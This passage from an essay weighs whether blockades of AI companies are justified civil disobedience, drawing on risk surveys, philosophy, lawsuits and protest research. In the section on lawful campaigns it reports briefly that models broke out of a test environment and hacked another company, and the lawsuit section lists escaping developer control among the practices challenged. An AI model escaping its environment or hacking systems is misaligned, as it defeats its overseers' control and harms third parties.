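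Ellen was more careful about other people's numbers. When the group's press release said that experts put the risk at 14–30%, he objected that this range combined a mean from one survey with a median from a smaller one that had a self-selection problem. He also made a precautionary argument that doesn't depend on the 99% figure. He argued that nobody should develop the technology unless someone can guarantee that its long-term risk is below some tiny threshold. This argument is easier to defend, although few new technologies come with such a guarantee.

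Readers of the forum where Ellen published the essay were unconvinced. One warned that people would look up what experts think, find that only a fringe minority believed the 99% figure, and write the group off as cranks. Another replied that climate groups had also gone beyond the science without obvious damage to their success. Going beyond the science may not hurt a group's publicity, but a group can be popular and still lack good evidence. A reader elsewhere complained that the essay spent a lot of space on the figure and left readers to work out why disruptive protest would help. Ellen conceded that this was fair.

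Stop AI would have done better to claim a lower risk. If a 5% risk of killing everyone is already a grave injustice, raising the figure to 99% adds little to the moral case and commits the group to an estimate it can't justify.

### Huemer's case for passivity

Some philosophers would advise even the more modest protester not to act. Huemer's *In Praise of Passivity* (2012) argues that voters, activists and leaders are often ignorant of basic facts that bear on policy. He adds that even experts understand little about how society works and can rarely predict what a policy will do, and that most people have little incentive to find out. He compares political actors to medieval doctors, whose remedies nearly always did nothing or made things worse (quoted in Econlib). As a rule of thumb, he says, nobody should forcibly impose requirements or restrictions on others unless almost all experts,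 able to debate freely, agree that it is worthwhile.

A blockade fails Huemer's test, because it stops people from going where they are entitled to go and experts disagree about both the danger and the remedy. Expert opinion may be moving towards the protesters' view. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But a majority still falls short of the near-unanimity Huemer asks for.

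The best reply is that inaction is also a choice under uncertainty. Medieval patients were often better off without a doctor because the body can heal itself, but doing nothing about AI development leaves the companies free to keep changing the world in ways nobody fully understands. The companies also fail the test if exposing people to a risk counts as imposing something on them, since there is no near-consensus among experts that building superintelligence is worthwhile. If a mistake would be irreversible, agreement might come too late to be useful.

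This reply shows that a protester need not wait for a consensus, but not that she knows what to do. She could have good evidence that AI is dangerous and almost none that blocking one company's door would reduce the danger. The blockade might turn people against her cause or help a less careful competitor. Huemer's argument therefore gives a much stronger reason to be wary of remedies than to ignore the danger.

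### The unilateralist's curse

A protester who has thought carefully should also consider what other careful people have decided. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes situations in which several well-meaning people could each take an action that affects them all. It shows that if each relies only on her own judgement, someone will act more often than is good for everyone.

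Suppose 20 groups are considering a disruptive protest that would damage their shared cause, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it a good idea. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. There is about an 88% chance that at least one group goes ahead, although none of them is reckless. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the problem to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner may have overpaid because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

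Real groups are more likely than independent ones to be wrong together, because people who fear AI read many of the same books and talk to each other. If all 20 groups always reached the same conclusion, the chance of the harmful protest would be only 10%, but their agreement would be no stronger evidence than one group's opinion.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should give weight to what the others think. In the example, if a group went ahead only when most of the 20 approved, the chance of the harmful protest would fall below one in a million. But a majority can also hold back something good, and reformers have often been right to ignore cautious allies. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle.

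PauseAI shares Stop AI's fear and could have blocked the same doors, but chose not to. Stop AI's members should have a good answer to PauseAI's reasons, though PauseAI's choice doesn't prove them wrong. In an online discussion of blockading OpenAI, one participant worried that a small minority might go ahead after most people who shared the concern had decided against it, and that this might polarise the issue or make the company's engineers hostile to safety work.

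The companies face the same problem. If several of them could build superintelligence and each judges the danger for itself, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to go ahead. More is at stake than with a mistaken sit-in, which can harm a movement for years, because a mistake about superintelligence could be permanent.

### The comparison with climate protest

Climate protesters can meet much of their burden by pointing to the science. Scientists have measured the rise in carbon dioxide and temperature, they understand how one causes the other, and they overwhelmingly agree that people are responsible. Someone who sits in a road to protest against new oil wells doesn't need to check the physics herself. AI protesters can't rely on experts in the same way. Hundreds of prominent people signed a statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global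 priority, but they could agree on that while disagreeing enormously about the odds. The AI systems that protesters fear most also don't exist yet, so nobody can measure what they do.

Scientists agree that emissions cause serious harm, but some climate protesters also claim that climate change will probably wipe out humanity or that blocking a particular road will reduce emissions. The scientific agreement doesn't establish either claim, so a protester who makes one needs further evidence, just as an AI protester would.

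When experts disagree about a danger, an AI protester has to understand more of the arguments herself and be open about how uncertain they are. Their disagreement doesn't show that the danger is small.

### Should costlier acts need better evidence?

Courts require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. A judge can order someone to pay compensation if he is more likely than not to be responsible, but a jury needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict him of a crime. Protesters should likewise need a stronger case the more they disrupt other people's lives. A woman who hands out leaflets needs little more than sincerity, one who sits in a company's lobby for an hour needs a reasonable case, and one who keeps hundreds of people from their work for a week needs a strong one.

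A defender of the protesters can reply that high stakes should lower the burden of proof. We don't expect people to be sure there is a fire before they set off the alarm, because a missed fire can kill people and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. High stakes can reduce the amount of evidence a protester needs, but she must still have some that people who don't share her outlook can check. Otherwise anyone could justify disruption by claiming that everyone's life is at stake, including a man who thinks a new telescope will summon hostile aliens. Even with such evidence, multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous loss may not show that an act is proportionate.

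AI protesters have evidence of the danger from expert surveys and the companies' own warnings. As far as the danger is concerned, this evidence is good enough to support a short, open blockade of a frontier AI company, but not an act that could be justified only if extinction were nearly certain.

Jurors and employees can't read a protester's mind, but they can look for signs that she hasn't met her burden. Such signs count against the protester but not against her claim about AI, since careless people are sometimes right.

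- She quotes only the highest estimates, or doesn't know whom a survey asked and what it counted as a catastrophe.
- She is far more certain than nearly all the experts and can't say what they have missed.
- She can't explain why an intelligent, decent person might work for an AI company.
- She can't think of anything that would change her mind, or she has predicted a disaster by a certain date and simply moved the date when it passed.
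- She knows that people who share her fear advised against the act, and she never asked them why.

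## Have lawful means been given a fair trial?

Even a protester with good evidence of a danger may not need to break the law, since she could write to legislators, sue the companies or march past their offices. Most accounts of civil disobedience therefore include a last-resort test, but they differ about how much a protester has to try first.

### Exhausted or fruitless

In its strict form, the test requires protesters to exhaust every lawful means before they break the law. Hardly anyone could pass, since there is always another letter to write or another election to wait for. Rawls called civil disobedience a last resort. He expected protesters to have first appealed to the majority in good faith and failed, but he did not require them to exhaust legal means, because "free speech is always possible". In his view, once the majority has proved "immovable or apathetic", protesters may reasonably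 think that further attempts would be fruitless.

Rawls made an exception for extreme cases. If a legislature banned the religion of a weak minority, its members wouldn't have to lobby that legislature before they disobeyed. He made no similar exception for people short of time, and expected them to allow "a decent period of time" for ordinary appeals. But the reason for the test covers slow remedies as well as hopeless ones. If a landlord plans to demolish a building tomorrow, a court date next month won't help the tenants. A reasonable version of the test, then, is whether further lawful attempts would be useless or too slow.

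Martin Luther King Jr. described how a campaign could meet such a test in his "Letter from Birmingham Jail". He wrote it in April 1963 to white clergymen who had called his protests against segregation untimely. A non-violent campaign, he explained, has four basic steps:

1. Collect the facts, to find out whether there is an injustice.
2. Negotiate.
3. Prepare for what will follow, which King called self-purification. His volunteers attended workshops and asked themselves whether they could take blows without hitting back, and whether they could endure jail.
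4. Take direct action.

In Birmingham, black leaders negotiated with the city's merchants, who promised to take down humiliating racial signs in their stores, but most of the signs stayed up. King's group then postponed its protests until after the mayoral election. When critics wanted him to give the new administration time as well, he replied that the new mayor was also a segregationist and would do nothing without pressure. King still wanted to negotiate, and he saw direct action as a way to force a community that had refused to negotiate to do so.

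### What lawful campaigns have achieved

Opponents of AI development have been writing open letters since at least March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed that statement, but the United States has not adopted the ban.

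Legislators have done little to restrict AI development. California passed a law in 2025 that makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, a year after its governor vetoed a stronger bill. The law doesn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that Congress has not regulated AI and that President Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves, though he has said he is open to more guardrails.

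The November 2026 elections may change this. Democrats won back control of Congress, and they stress the need to regulate AI. But the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, and Trump can veto its bills. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

Lawful demonstrations have attracted attention but have not produced the ban the marchers want. In *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, Raemon (2026) explained the decision to join a protest outside Anthropic. The protesters' main demand was that the government ban recursive self-improvement or that the companies give it up voluntarily. Raemon had tried for years to engage with Anthropic on its merits, and had concluded that the company was steering politicians towards regulations far too weak to make the world safe. If so, Anthropic is partly responsible for the failure of the lawful means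 its defenders recommend.

OpenAI has twice paused some of its work, but neither pause was clearly the result of a campaign. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, traced the first pause to an incident in July 2026, when the company's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company. The second pause came in September, around the time Florida went to court to stop the company from developing new models.

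### A lawsuit and a fight over data centres

The most ambitious lawful attempt to stop frontier development began on 12 November 2026, when four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the groups describe the July incident and quote the companies' warnings. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

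The groups rely on a Californian law that lets courts order businesses to stop unlawful or unfair practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that they call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement
- developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is about as capable as people across the board
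- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The complaint about hacking probably has the firmest legal basis, because hacking is already illegal. But a judge could deal with it by ordering better security, without freezing development. The groups most need to win on the first two practices, which no American statute plainly forbids. They must also show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property, and they claim it did by forcing them to divert resources from other work.

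No court had ruled on the case by 13 November, and no defendant had filed a response. Other cases suggest that the groups may have to wait. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, alleging that the company had launched ChatGPT deceptively and disregarded safety warnings, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). In September the state's attorney general asked for an order to halt the development of new models, arguing that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The judge had still not decided by mid-November. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models the week before Florida's request (Downing, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*). But Bot Mutiny, relying on Reuters, puts the pause after Florida's filing, so it isn't clear whether the lawsuit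 caused it.

Local opponents of data centres, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI, have had far more visible success. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. State legislators filed more than 300 bills about data centres in the first six weeks of the year, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. The number of active opposition groups more than doubled in the quarter, to 833, according to Data Center Watch (2026). In the next quarter, opponents blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

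Many of these groups use ordinary local politics. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes an 18-month moratorium, or temporary ban, in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and another in an Arkansas county that runs through 2031. Seventeen measures related to data centres had advanced towards the ballot. Police have treated some of the opposition as unlawful. Wilkins (2026), in *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers*, counted at least 37 arrests by early August and found that those arrested felt their elected officials were deferring to technology companies. One was an Indiana man who had refused to identify himself before speaking at a public meeting.

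The totals exaggerate how much the opposition has slowed AI. They combine cancelled projects with delayed ones, and a company that loses one site may build on another. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) notes that investment was still rising. Shortages of power and grid equipment also delay projects. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) cites a report that up to half of the data centres due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late, and mentions these shortages as well as local resistance.

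The campaigns against data centres are evidence against the claim that lawful opposition to AI is useless. Their supporters have won votes and changed local rules within months. An AI protester can answer that these campaigns are mostly about water, electricity bills, noise and land, which a county can regulate. She wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, which they might do in data centres that already exist. That is a good reason to doubt that local victories will be enough, but it doesn't justify staying out of the campaigns. She could also try to persuade the same voters to care about superintelligence.

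### The argument from short timelines

Many AI protesters would say that even promising lawful means are too slow. Their argument has four steps:

1. Recursive self-improvement may begin soon, and after that it may be impossible to stop AI.
2. Laws, elections and lawsuits may take longer than that.
3. A remedy that comes too late is useless.
4. Protesters therefore don't have to wait for lawful means to fail before they break the law.

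The argument's first step, that recursive self-improvement is close, has respectable support, including warnings from Anthropic. The groups suing in San Francisco also believe it, but they chose to go to court.

The second step is weaker, because institutions can move quickly when people are frightened enough. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, Congress took 18 days to pass a $700 billion rescue of the financial system. A judge can also order a temporary halt long before a trial. But legislators and judges often take years, so protesters can't count on them to act quickly.

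A common objection is that any urgent cause could make the same argument. Climate campaigners say time is running out to prevent irreversible warming, and opponents of abortion believe that more lives are lost with every day of delay. If urgency excused each group from trying lawful means first, the last-resort test would restrain hardly anyone. Rawls similarly worried that if many groups with equally good cases broke the law at once, they could damage respect for a just constitution and the public might stop listening to any of them. He suggested that such groups coordinate, and warned that an injured group is tempted to overrate its own claims.

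Some causes really are urgent, so the objection doesn't refute the argument from short timelines, but it does show that a protester needs more than a feeling of urgency. She should be able to give people outside her movement evidence of roughly how much time is left, and explain why a particular lawful remedy would take longer than that.

Giving a date is risky because forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2021 professional forecasters expected the best AI system in mid-2022 to solve about 13% of the problems in a test of competition mathematics, and it solved about 50%. In recent years forecasters have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it, which supports the protesters' case. But there has been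 time for several lawsuits and two national elections since October 2024, when Stop AI announced its first sit-in, so anyone who thought then that it was too late for either was mistaken.

A protester doesn't need an exact date, however. Suppose she has good reason to think that a law would take two years to pass and enforce, and that there is a 20% chance AI will pass the point of no return before then. She shouldn't ignore the risk that the law would come too late if everyone's life may depend on it. But there is an 80% chance that the law would arrive in time, so she can't call legislation useless.

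Short timelines also weaken the case for many kinds of civil disobedience. A sit-in meant to win over the public works only if the public then persuades legislators to act, so it depends on the same slow institutions as a lawful march. Obstruction could avoid those institutions, but only if it stopped the dangerous work, which no brief blockade has done. The best reply is King's argument that disobedience can make institutions move faster. This argument more easily justifies breaking the law to demand an early vote or hearing than breaking it as a substitute for one.

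### What a protester should be able to show

A protester who claims that lawful means have failed should be able to say who asked for what, whom they asked, and what answer they got. The requests must resemble her own demand. A refusal to pause for six months is some evidence of how companies would respond to a demand for a permanent ban, but a county's refusal to limit noise from a data centre is not. She should also have given people a realistic chance to respond, and know about any lawful attempt still under way.

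A protester doesn't have to try every lawful means herself. If the companies have already ignored thousands of people who signed a letter, they are unlikely to change course because a student sends another. Rawls also wrote about the failed appeals of a minority, not of each member. The movement's record is therefore enough to show whether lawful means work, though she should know that record if she relies on it. A Stop AI member can cite PauseAI's marches, but should be able to explain why she has given up on lawful protest when PauseAI has not.

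The people arrested at Anthropic's doors on 19 November 2026 could point to more than three years of letters and demonstrations that had not produced a binding limit on superintelligence. But the lawsuit in San Francisco was only a week old, and voters had chosen a new Congress 16 days earlier. When critics wanted King to wait for Birmingham's new mayor, he could answer that the mayor was a segregationist. That answer is weaker against a Congress whose new leaders want to regulate AI, so the protesters would have to argue mainly that time is short. Under the last-resort test, they could justify a brief, open protest to make Congress or the courts hurry, but not an attempt to shut the company down before either has had a chance to act.

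## Is the harm proportionate, and will the act help?

Even if time is too short to wait for legislators and courts, a protester's act must still be proportionate, meaning that the harm it does must not exceed the good one can expect from it. The chance of success matters because an act that will probably achieve nothing has little expected good to weigh against its harm. But even a small chance of getting a good law passed sooner can be worth a small inconvenience.

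### Which harms count

People who can't get into a blockaded building lose working time, and some will be frightened because they can't immediately tell whether the strangers at the door are peaceful. In November 2025, OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown over a threat that a senior member of Stop AI had purportedly made, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Staff who remember that day have more reason to fear the next protest, even if it is harmless.

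A blockade also disrupts couriers, cleaners and other tenants of the building, and police clearing a doorway can't answer other calls. Some harms are unlikely but serious, such as a blocked exit during a fire. *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) quotes San Francisco's district attorney as saying that the verdict against OpenAI's blockaders rejected the notion that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Whether a particular blockade endangers anyone depends on facts such as how many exits stay open, so a judge should ask for them.

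A protest can also damage public trust by making people less willing to settle disputes through the law. And it can damage its own cause. If voters come to associate AI safety with protesters locking doors, legislators may stop listening to PauseAI as well as Stop AI.

The company's lost work is harder to classify. If the company is unjustly endangering everyone, it has little ground to complain about losing a morning's work. But someone judging the protest who is unsure about the danger should count at least some of the loss, especially since the protest may also disrupt people in the building who work on making AI safe. The protester's own discomfort counts for less, because she chose it.

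### A blockade in numbers

Suppose a blockade keeps 500 people from their work for three hours each. It costs them 1,500 hours, or about two months of one person's life. Suppose it also cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the expected benefit is:

8,200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 8.2 lives

"Expected" here means the average over a huge number of such blockades, nearly all of which would save nobody. If each person has 40 years left, 8.2 lives saved is almost 2.9 million hours of life. That is around 1,900 times the hours lost to the blockade, so the blockade looks easily worthwhile.

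But the same calculation seems to justify much worse acts. If killing a security guard would reduce the risk by the same amount, it would save eight lives for the loss of one, yet hardly anyone accepts that this would justify the killing.

The calculation also assumes that the blockade can't do any harm to its cause. Suppose instead that it has a 55% chance of cutting the risk by one in a billion and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, perhaps because it discredits everyone who wants regulation. The expected benefit is now:

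(0.55 × 8.2) − (0.45 × 8.2) = 0.82 lives

On these numbers, killing the guard would do more harm than it prevented, while the blockade would still be worth far more than 1,500 hours. But this result depends on the assumed effect being so small. If the act could change the risk by one in a million, the same odds would give an expected benefit of 820 lives, and the calculation would again favour killing the guard.

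The odds matter as much as the size of the effect. If the original blockade had a 45% chance of helping and a 55% chance of backfiring, its expected effect would be a net loss of 0.82 lives. Nobody can estimate a protest's odds of helping accurately enough to tell 45% from 55%.

High stakes alone can't show that a protest is worthwhile. Lawrence (2019), in *Climate Emergency and the Case for Civil Disobedience*, defended climate protesters by arguing that they can't be certain their tactics will work but recognise that inaction would be far worse. This is a good argument only if the protest is more likely to help than to backfire, because higher stakes make a protest worse if it is more likely to backfire.

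### Why the numbers don't justify killing the guard

Many philosophers think morality limits what we may do to people, even when breaking those limits would have better results. Nozick called such limits side constraints. In the usual example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient, even though transplanting his organs would save five others. A constraint against killing protects the guard in the same way. Delaying someone for three hours is a much smaller imposition, and a good enough reason can justify it.

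Some philosophers who accept side constraints think the constraints can be overridden when enough lives are at stake, and human extinction is the most extreme such case. But the killer in the example would cause the certain death of one guard for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving eight billion people. Someone who would allow killing in a true emergency can still require that it be likely to work.

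Other philosophers distrust any calculation that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous number. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to save a trillion lives by magic in return. If you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected benefit is 1,000 lives, so you should apparently hand over the wallet. Anyone who reasons this way can be exploited by people who make large enough promises. The eighteenth-century French naturalist Buffon proposed treating every chance below one in 10,000 as zero, which would reduce the expected benefit of the blockade to zero.

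Buffon's rule is too crude. One vote may have only a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a national election, but it can still be worth casting because the result affects so many people. The better objection is that we can estimate the chance that a vote matters from polls and past results, but we have no such basis for saying that a blockade cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion. It could cut the risk by one in a trillion, or slightly increase it.

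A judge can also evaluate the general policy instead of the single act. If everyone who feared a catastrophe used whatever force their own calculations favoured, some would be acting on serious mistakes. People who hope to save the world are tempted to overestimate their chances. Their opponents could also use the same reasoning to justify attacking them. A policy of brief, open and non-violent obstruction does much less damage when the people who follow it are wrong.

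A protester might reply that her policy is narrower and permits violence only when the danger is real and the violence would prevent it. But people who follow this policy have to act on what they believe about the danger, and those who are mistaken will also believe that they meet its conditions.

Side constraints and the dangers of a general policy of allowing serious violence are good reasons to reject it, even when its expected benefits outweigh its harms, but they don't rule out a three-hour blockade. It is better to judge a blockade by whether its harm is modest and whether there is decent evidence that such protests help, leaving aside the billions of lives that may be at stake.

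### Experiments on disruptive protest

The best-known evidence that disruption backfires comes from six experiments in *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), which had 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology website Psyciencia. Participants gave less support to movements that used more extreme actions, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of the cause. They tended to see extreme actions as immoral and to identify less with the people who took them. Activists may not expect this effect. In an earlier version of the research, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they thought these would win popular support.

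*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a French experiment on protests closer to those against AI. Researchers showed each person in a representative sample of 8,001 either no protest or one of four: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport, or damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and support fell further as the protests became more extreme.

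Ozden objects that such experiments guarantee every protest an audience. In real life, newspapers ignore most marches and report blockades, so a blockade could win more supporters overall even if it persuades a smaller share of the people who hear about it. This is a fair objection to experiments that only compare blockades with marches. But if hearing about a blockade makes people less supportive than hearing about no protest, as in France, more publicity loses more support.

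Other researchers have found that the backlash is mostly against the protesters rather than their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which blockades and spray paint reduced support for the activists but not for climate action. Joly found that people disliked mass obstruction but didn't become significantly less supportive of its goals.

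Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, used 100 real news articles about protests instead of invented examples. The preliminary results compare 2,573 British adults who had just read one of the articles with 649 who had not. Among the readers, support for environmental policies was 3% higher, from a baseline of 47%, but the share who saw themselves as environmentalists was 5% lower, from a baseline of 54%. It seems that people can accept protesters' policies and still decide that they are not like the protesters.

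### Can radicals help moderates?

Unpopular protesters may still help their cause by making its more moderate groups look reasonable. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. If it applies to AI protests, Stop AI could increase support for PauseAI even while losing support itself.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the idea in two experiments with 2,772 participants. In the climate change experiment, participants first read about a group that either held peaceful marches or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. They then all read the same description of a moderate group. Average support for the moderate group was 69.3 out of 100 after the peaceful version and 73.2 after the violent one. The radical group lost support in both experiments. Its tactics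 increased support for the moderates, while more radical demands made little difference. But participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which made the contrast unusually easy to notice.

Ostarek and colleagues at Social Change Lab, a British research group, looked for the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022 activists from Just Stop Oil, which wanted Britain to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects, spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. The researchers surveyed 1,741 people beforehand and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, but the link was weak, at about 0.09 points of support per point of awareness. They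 did not become more supportive of climate policies. The estimate there was slightly negative, but that could easily have been chance.

The M25 study had no comparison group, and a United Nations climate summit was under way during the same two weeks. The summit could explain the overall rise in support for Friends of the Earth, but it doesn't explain as well why support rose more among people who had heard more about Just Stop Oil.

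Later evidence has been less encouraging. The French experiment found no radical flank effect. In Germany, *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments about the moderate group Fridays for Future and the more disruptive Last Generation. After a burst of coverage of Last Generation, articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future. So did comments on left-leaning news sites, but comments on right-leaning sites became more hostile. None of the gains lasted.

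PauseAI shouldn't count on even a temporary benefit, because the public would first have to distinguish it from Stop AI. The two groups have similar names and overlapping histories, and an AI company that wanted to discredit both would have a strong reason to blur the difference.

### What the climate record shows

Climate groups have used civil disobedience far more than AI protesters have. In April 2019 Extinction Rebellion blocked roads and bridges in central London for more than a week, and on 1 May the House of Commons declared a climate emergency. The declaration didn't oblige the government to do anything, and school strikes were also drawing attention to the climate, so it is hard to say how much the blockades achieved.

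In October 2019, Extinction Rebellion activists climbed onto a London Underground train during the morning rush hour, and furious commuters dragged them off. Electric public transport was a strange target for a climate group. *Do disruptive protests work?* found that disruptive actions with no clear link to their cause reduced support for the protesters, though they often brought more news coverage and donations. Protesters against AI development would find it harder to justify blocking a motorway than blockading the entrance to OpenAI, which is clearly connected to their cause.

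Just Stop Oil ended its disruptive protests in March 2025, saying it had achieved its demand. Britain's Labour government had by then adopted a ban on new oil and gas licences in the North Sea. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) examined three years of news coverage and opinion polls and concluded that nobody can know whether the parties would have taken different positions without the protests.

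In Berglund and colleagues' survey of 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted. Only about 14% of the articles that mentioned the group also mentioned oil and gas licences. Coverage of the licences tended to rise with coverage of the group, except in the months of heaviest coverage, when journalists focused on the protesters themselves. The great majority of sampled articles from April 2022 quoted an activist, but by June 2023 the proportion had roughly halved. A tenth blockade may therefore do less good than the first while harming the public just as much.

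Just Stop Oil was very unpopular, with only 16% of the public viewing it favourably, but concern about climate change stayed high throughout its campaign. Support for banning new licences dipped in mid-2023 and later recovered. Berglund and colleagues attribute the dip mainly to the Conservative government's arguments about energy security, because the people who changed their minds were mostly Conservative voters.

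Conservative ministers also cited Just Stop Oil to justify tougher laws against protest. Berglund and colleagues think it would be unfair to blame the protesters for their own repression. That seems right as a judgement about responsibility, but a protester who can foresee such laws should still count them among the harms of her protest, because they will also restrict people who never joined her.

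German data are more favourable to civil disobedience. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* (Brehm and Gruhl, 2024) compared survey answers that people happened to give just before and just after prominent protests between 2016 and 2020. Across 24,535 responses, the share of people concerned about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher in the two weeks after a protest. It rose by 1.6 points after confrontational protests, such as blockades of coal mines, and by 1.0 point after marches, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. Protesters who want to raise the alarm are trying to increase concern, though people can become more concerned about a problem without supporting those who protest about it.

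### Do the results carry over to AI?

These researchers studied other causes, mostly climate change. When the first public protests against catastrophic risks from AI took place in 2023, *Go Mobilize* noted that there was no significant research on whether they worked. Social Change Lab has since proposed an experiment in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, but it would test messages about AI, not blockades. For now, anyone who predicts the effect of an AI blockade has to extrapolate from other movements.

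Experts on protest are less confident that disruption works when a cause is little known. Social Change Lab surveyed 120 academics for *An expert survey on social movements and protest*, and 69% thought disruptive tactics could be effective for a cause with high awareness and support, such as climate change. For a cause with low awareness and support, 48% thought disruption at least somewhat effective and 42% thought it at least somewhat ineffective. The researchers chose many of the academics themselves and asked them to recruit others, so these figures may not represent the whole field.

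AI is no longer obscure. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Pew poll in which American adults took an overwhelmingly negative view of AI despite using it more than ever. But someone can dislike AI because it threatens her job without having heard the argument that superintelligence might kill her. The public is therefore sympathetic to the protesters but unfamiliar with their message. Just Stop Oil couldn't get its demand across even though nearly everyone already knew about climate change, and "ban recursive self-improvement" is harder to understand than "stop new oil licences".

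The public's unfamiliarity with the dangers of AI could also help. Brehm and Gruhl found that protests raised concern more when fewer people were already concerned, which suggests that a blockade might raise more concern about AI than about the climate. But a large majority of Germans were worried about climate change throughout the study period, so the data can't show what happens when most people haven't thought about a danger.

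The laboratory results may be a better guide to how people will react to AI protests than the climate record. Mayrhofer and colleagues point out that studies that found a backlash mostly used fictional activists, while studies of real groups more often found neutral or positive effects. They suggest that laboratory experiments capture a first impression, which may fade once people have seen the same activists in the news many times. Most people have never heard of Stop AI, so a blockade may well give them their first impression of it.

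In 2023 Animal Rising, an animal-rights group, disrupted the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race. Social Change Lab's *Short and long-term effects of disruptive animal rights protest* describes polls taken just before the protest, just after it and six months later. According to *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals*, Social Change Lab's researchers concluded that disruptive protests can damage attitudes towards animals at first but that the backlash doesn't last. This is somewhat encouraging for AI protesters, though a temporary backlash would still matter if it came just before a vote on a bill.

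A single short blockade of an AI company will probably get some attention, make the protesters unpopular and change opinions about regulation very little. Since it takes only a few hours of other people's time, a judge could reasonably find it proportionate even with a modest chance of success, provided it leaves exits clear and targets the company whose work the protesters oppose. A protester who wants to shut a company for weeks, or to repeat a blockade that has already produced mostly hostile coverage, would need much better evidence that it would help than anyone now has.

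## Does the act respect democratic decision-making?

A blockade that does more good than harm can still wrong people by taking a decision away from them. Americans disagree about how far AI companies should go, and each adult citizen has one vote to influence the answer. If a few dozen people could settle the question by sitting in doorways, everyone else's vote would count for less.

### Equal votes and fair compromise

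In *Democracy and disobedience* (1973), the philosopher Peter Singer examined the common view that breaking the law is much harder to justify in a democracy than in a dictatorship. He began with small, simple societies, such as students who share a common room and vote on which newspapers to buy. One student thinks the winning paper is racist, so every morning he throws it away before anyone can read it. Even if he is right about the paper, the other students also have strong views about what belongs in the room, and they have agreed not to impose them on him.

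Singer called this kind of arrangement a fair compromise, because everyone would like to get her own way and only a vote gives nobody more ultimate power than anyone else. The student who throws the paper away accepts the compromise only when he wins. Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, considers a similar answer to the question of why someone ought to obey a law, which is that people made it through procedures that gave them all an equal say.

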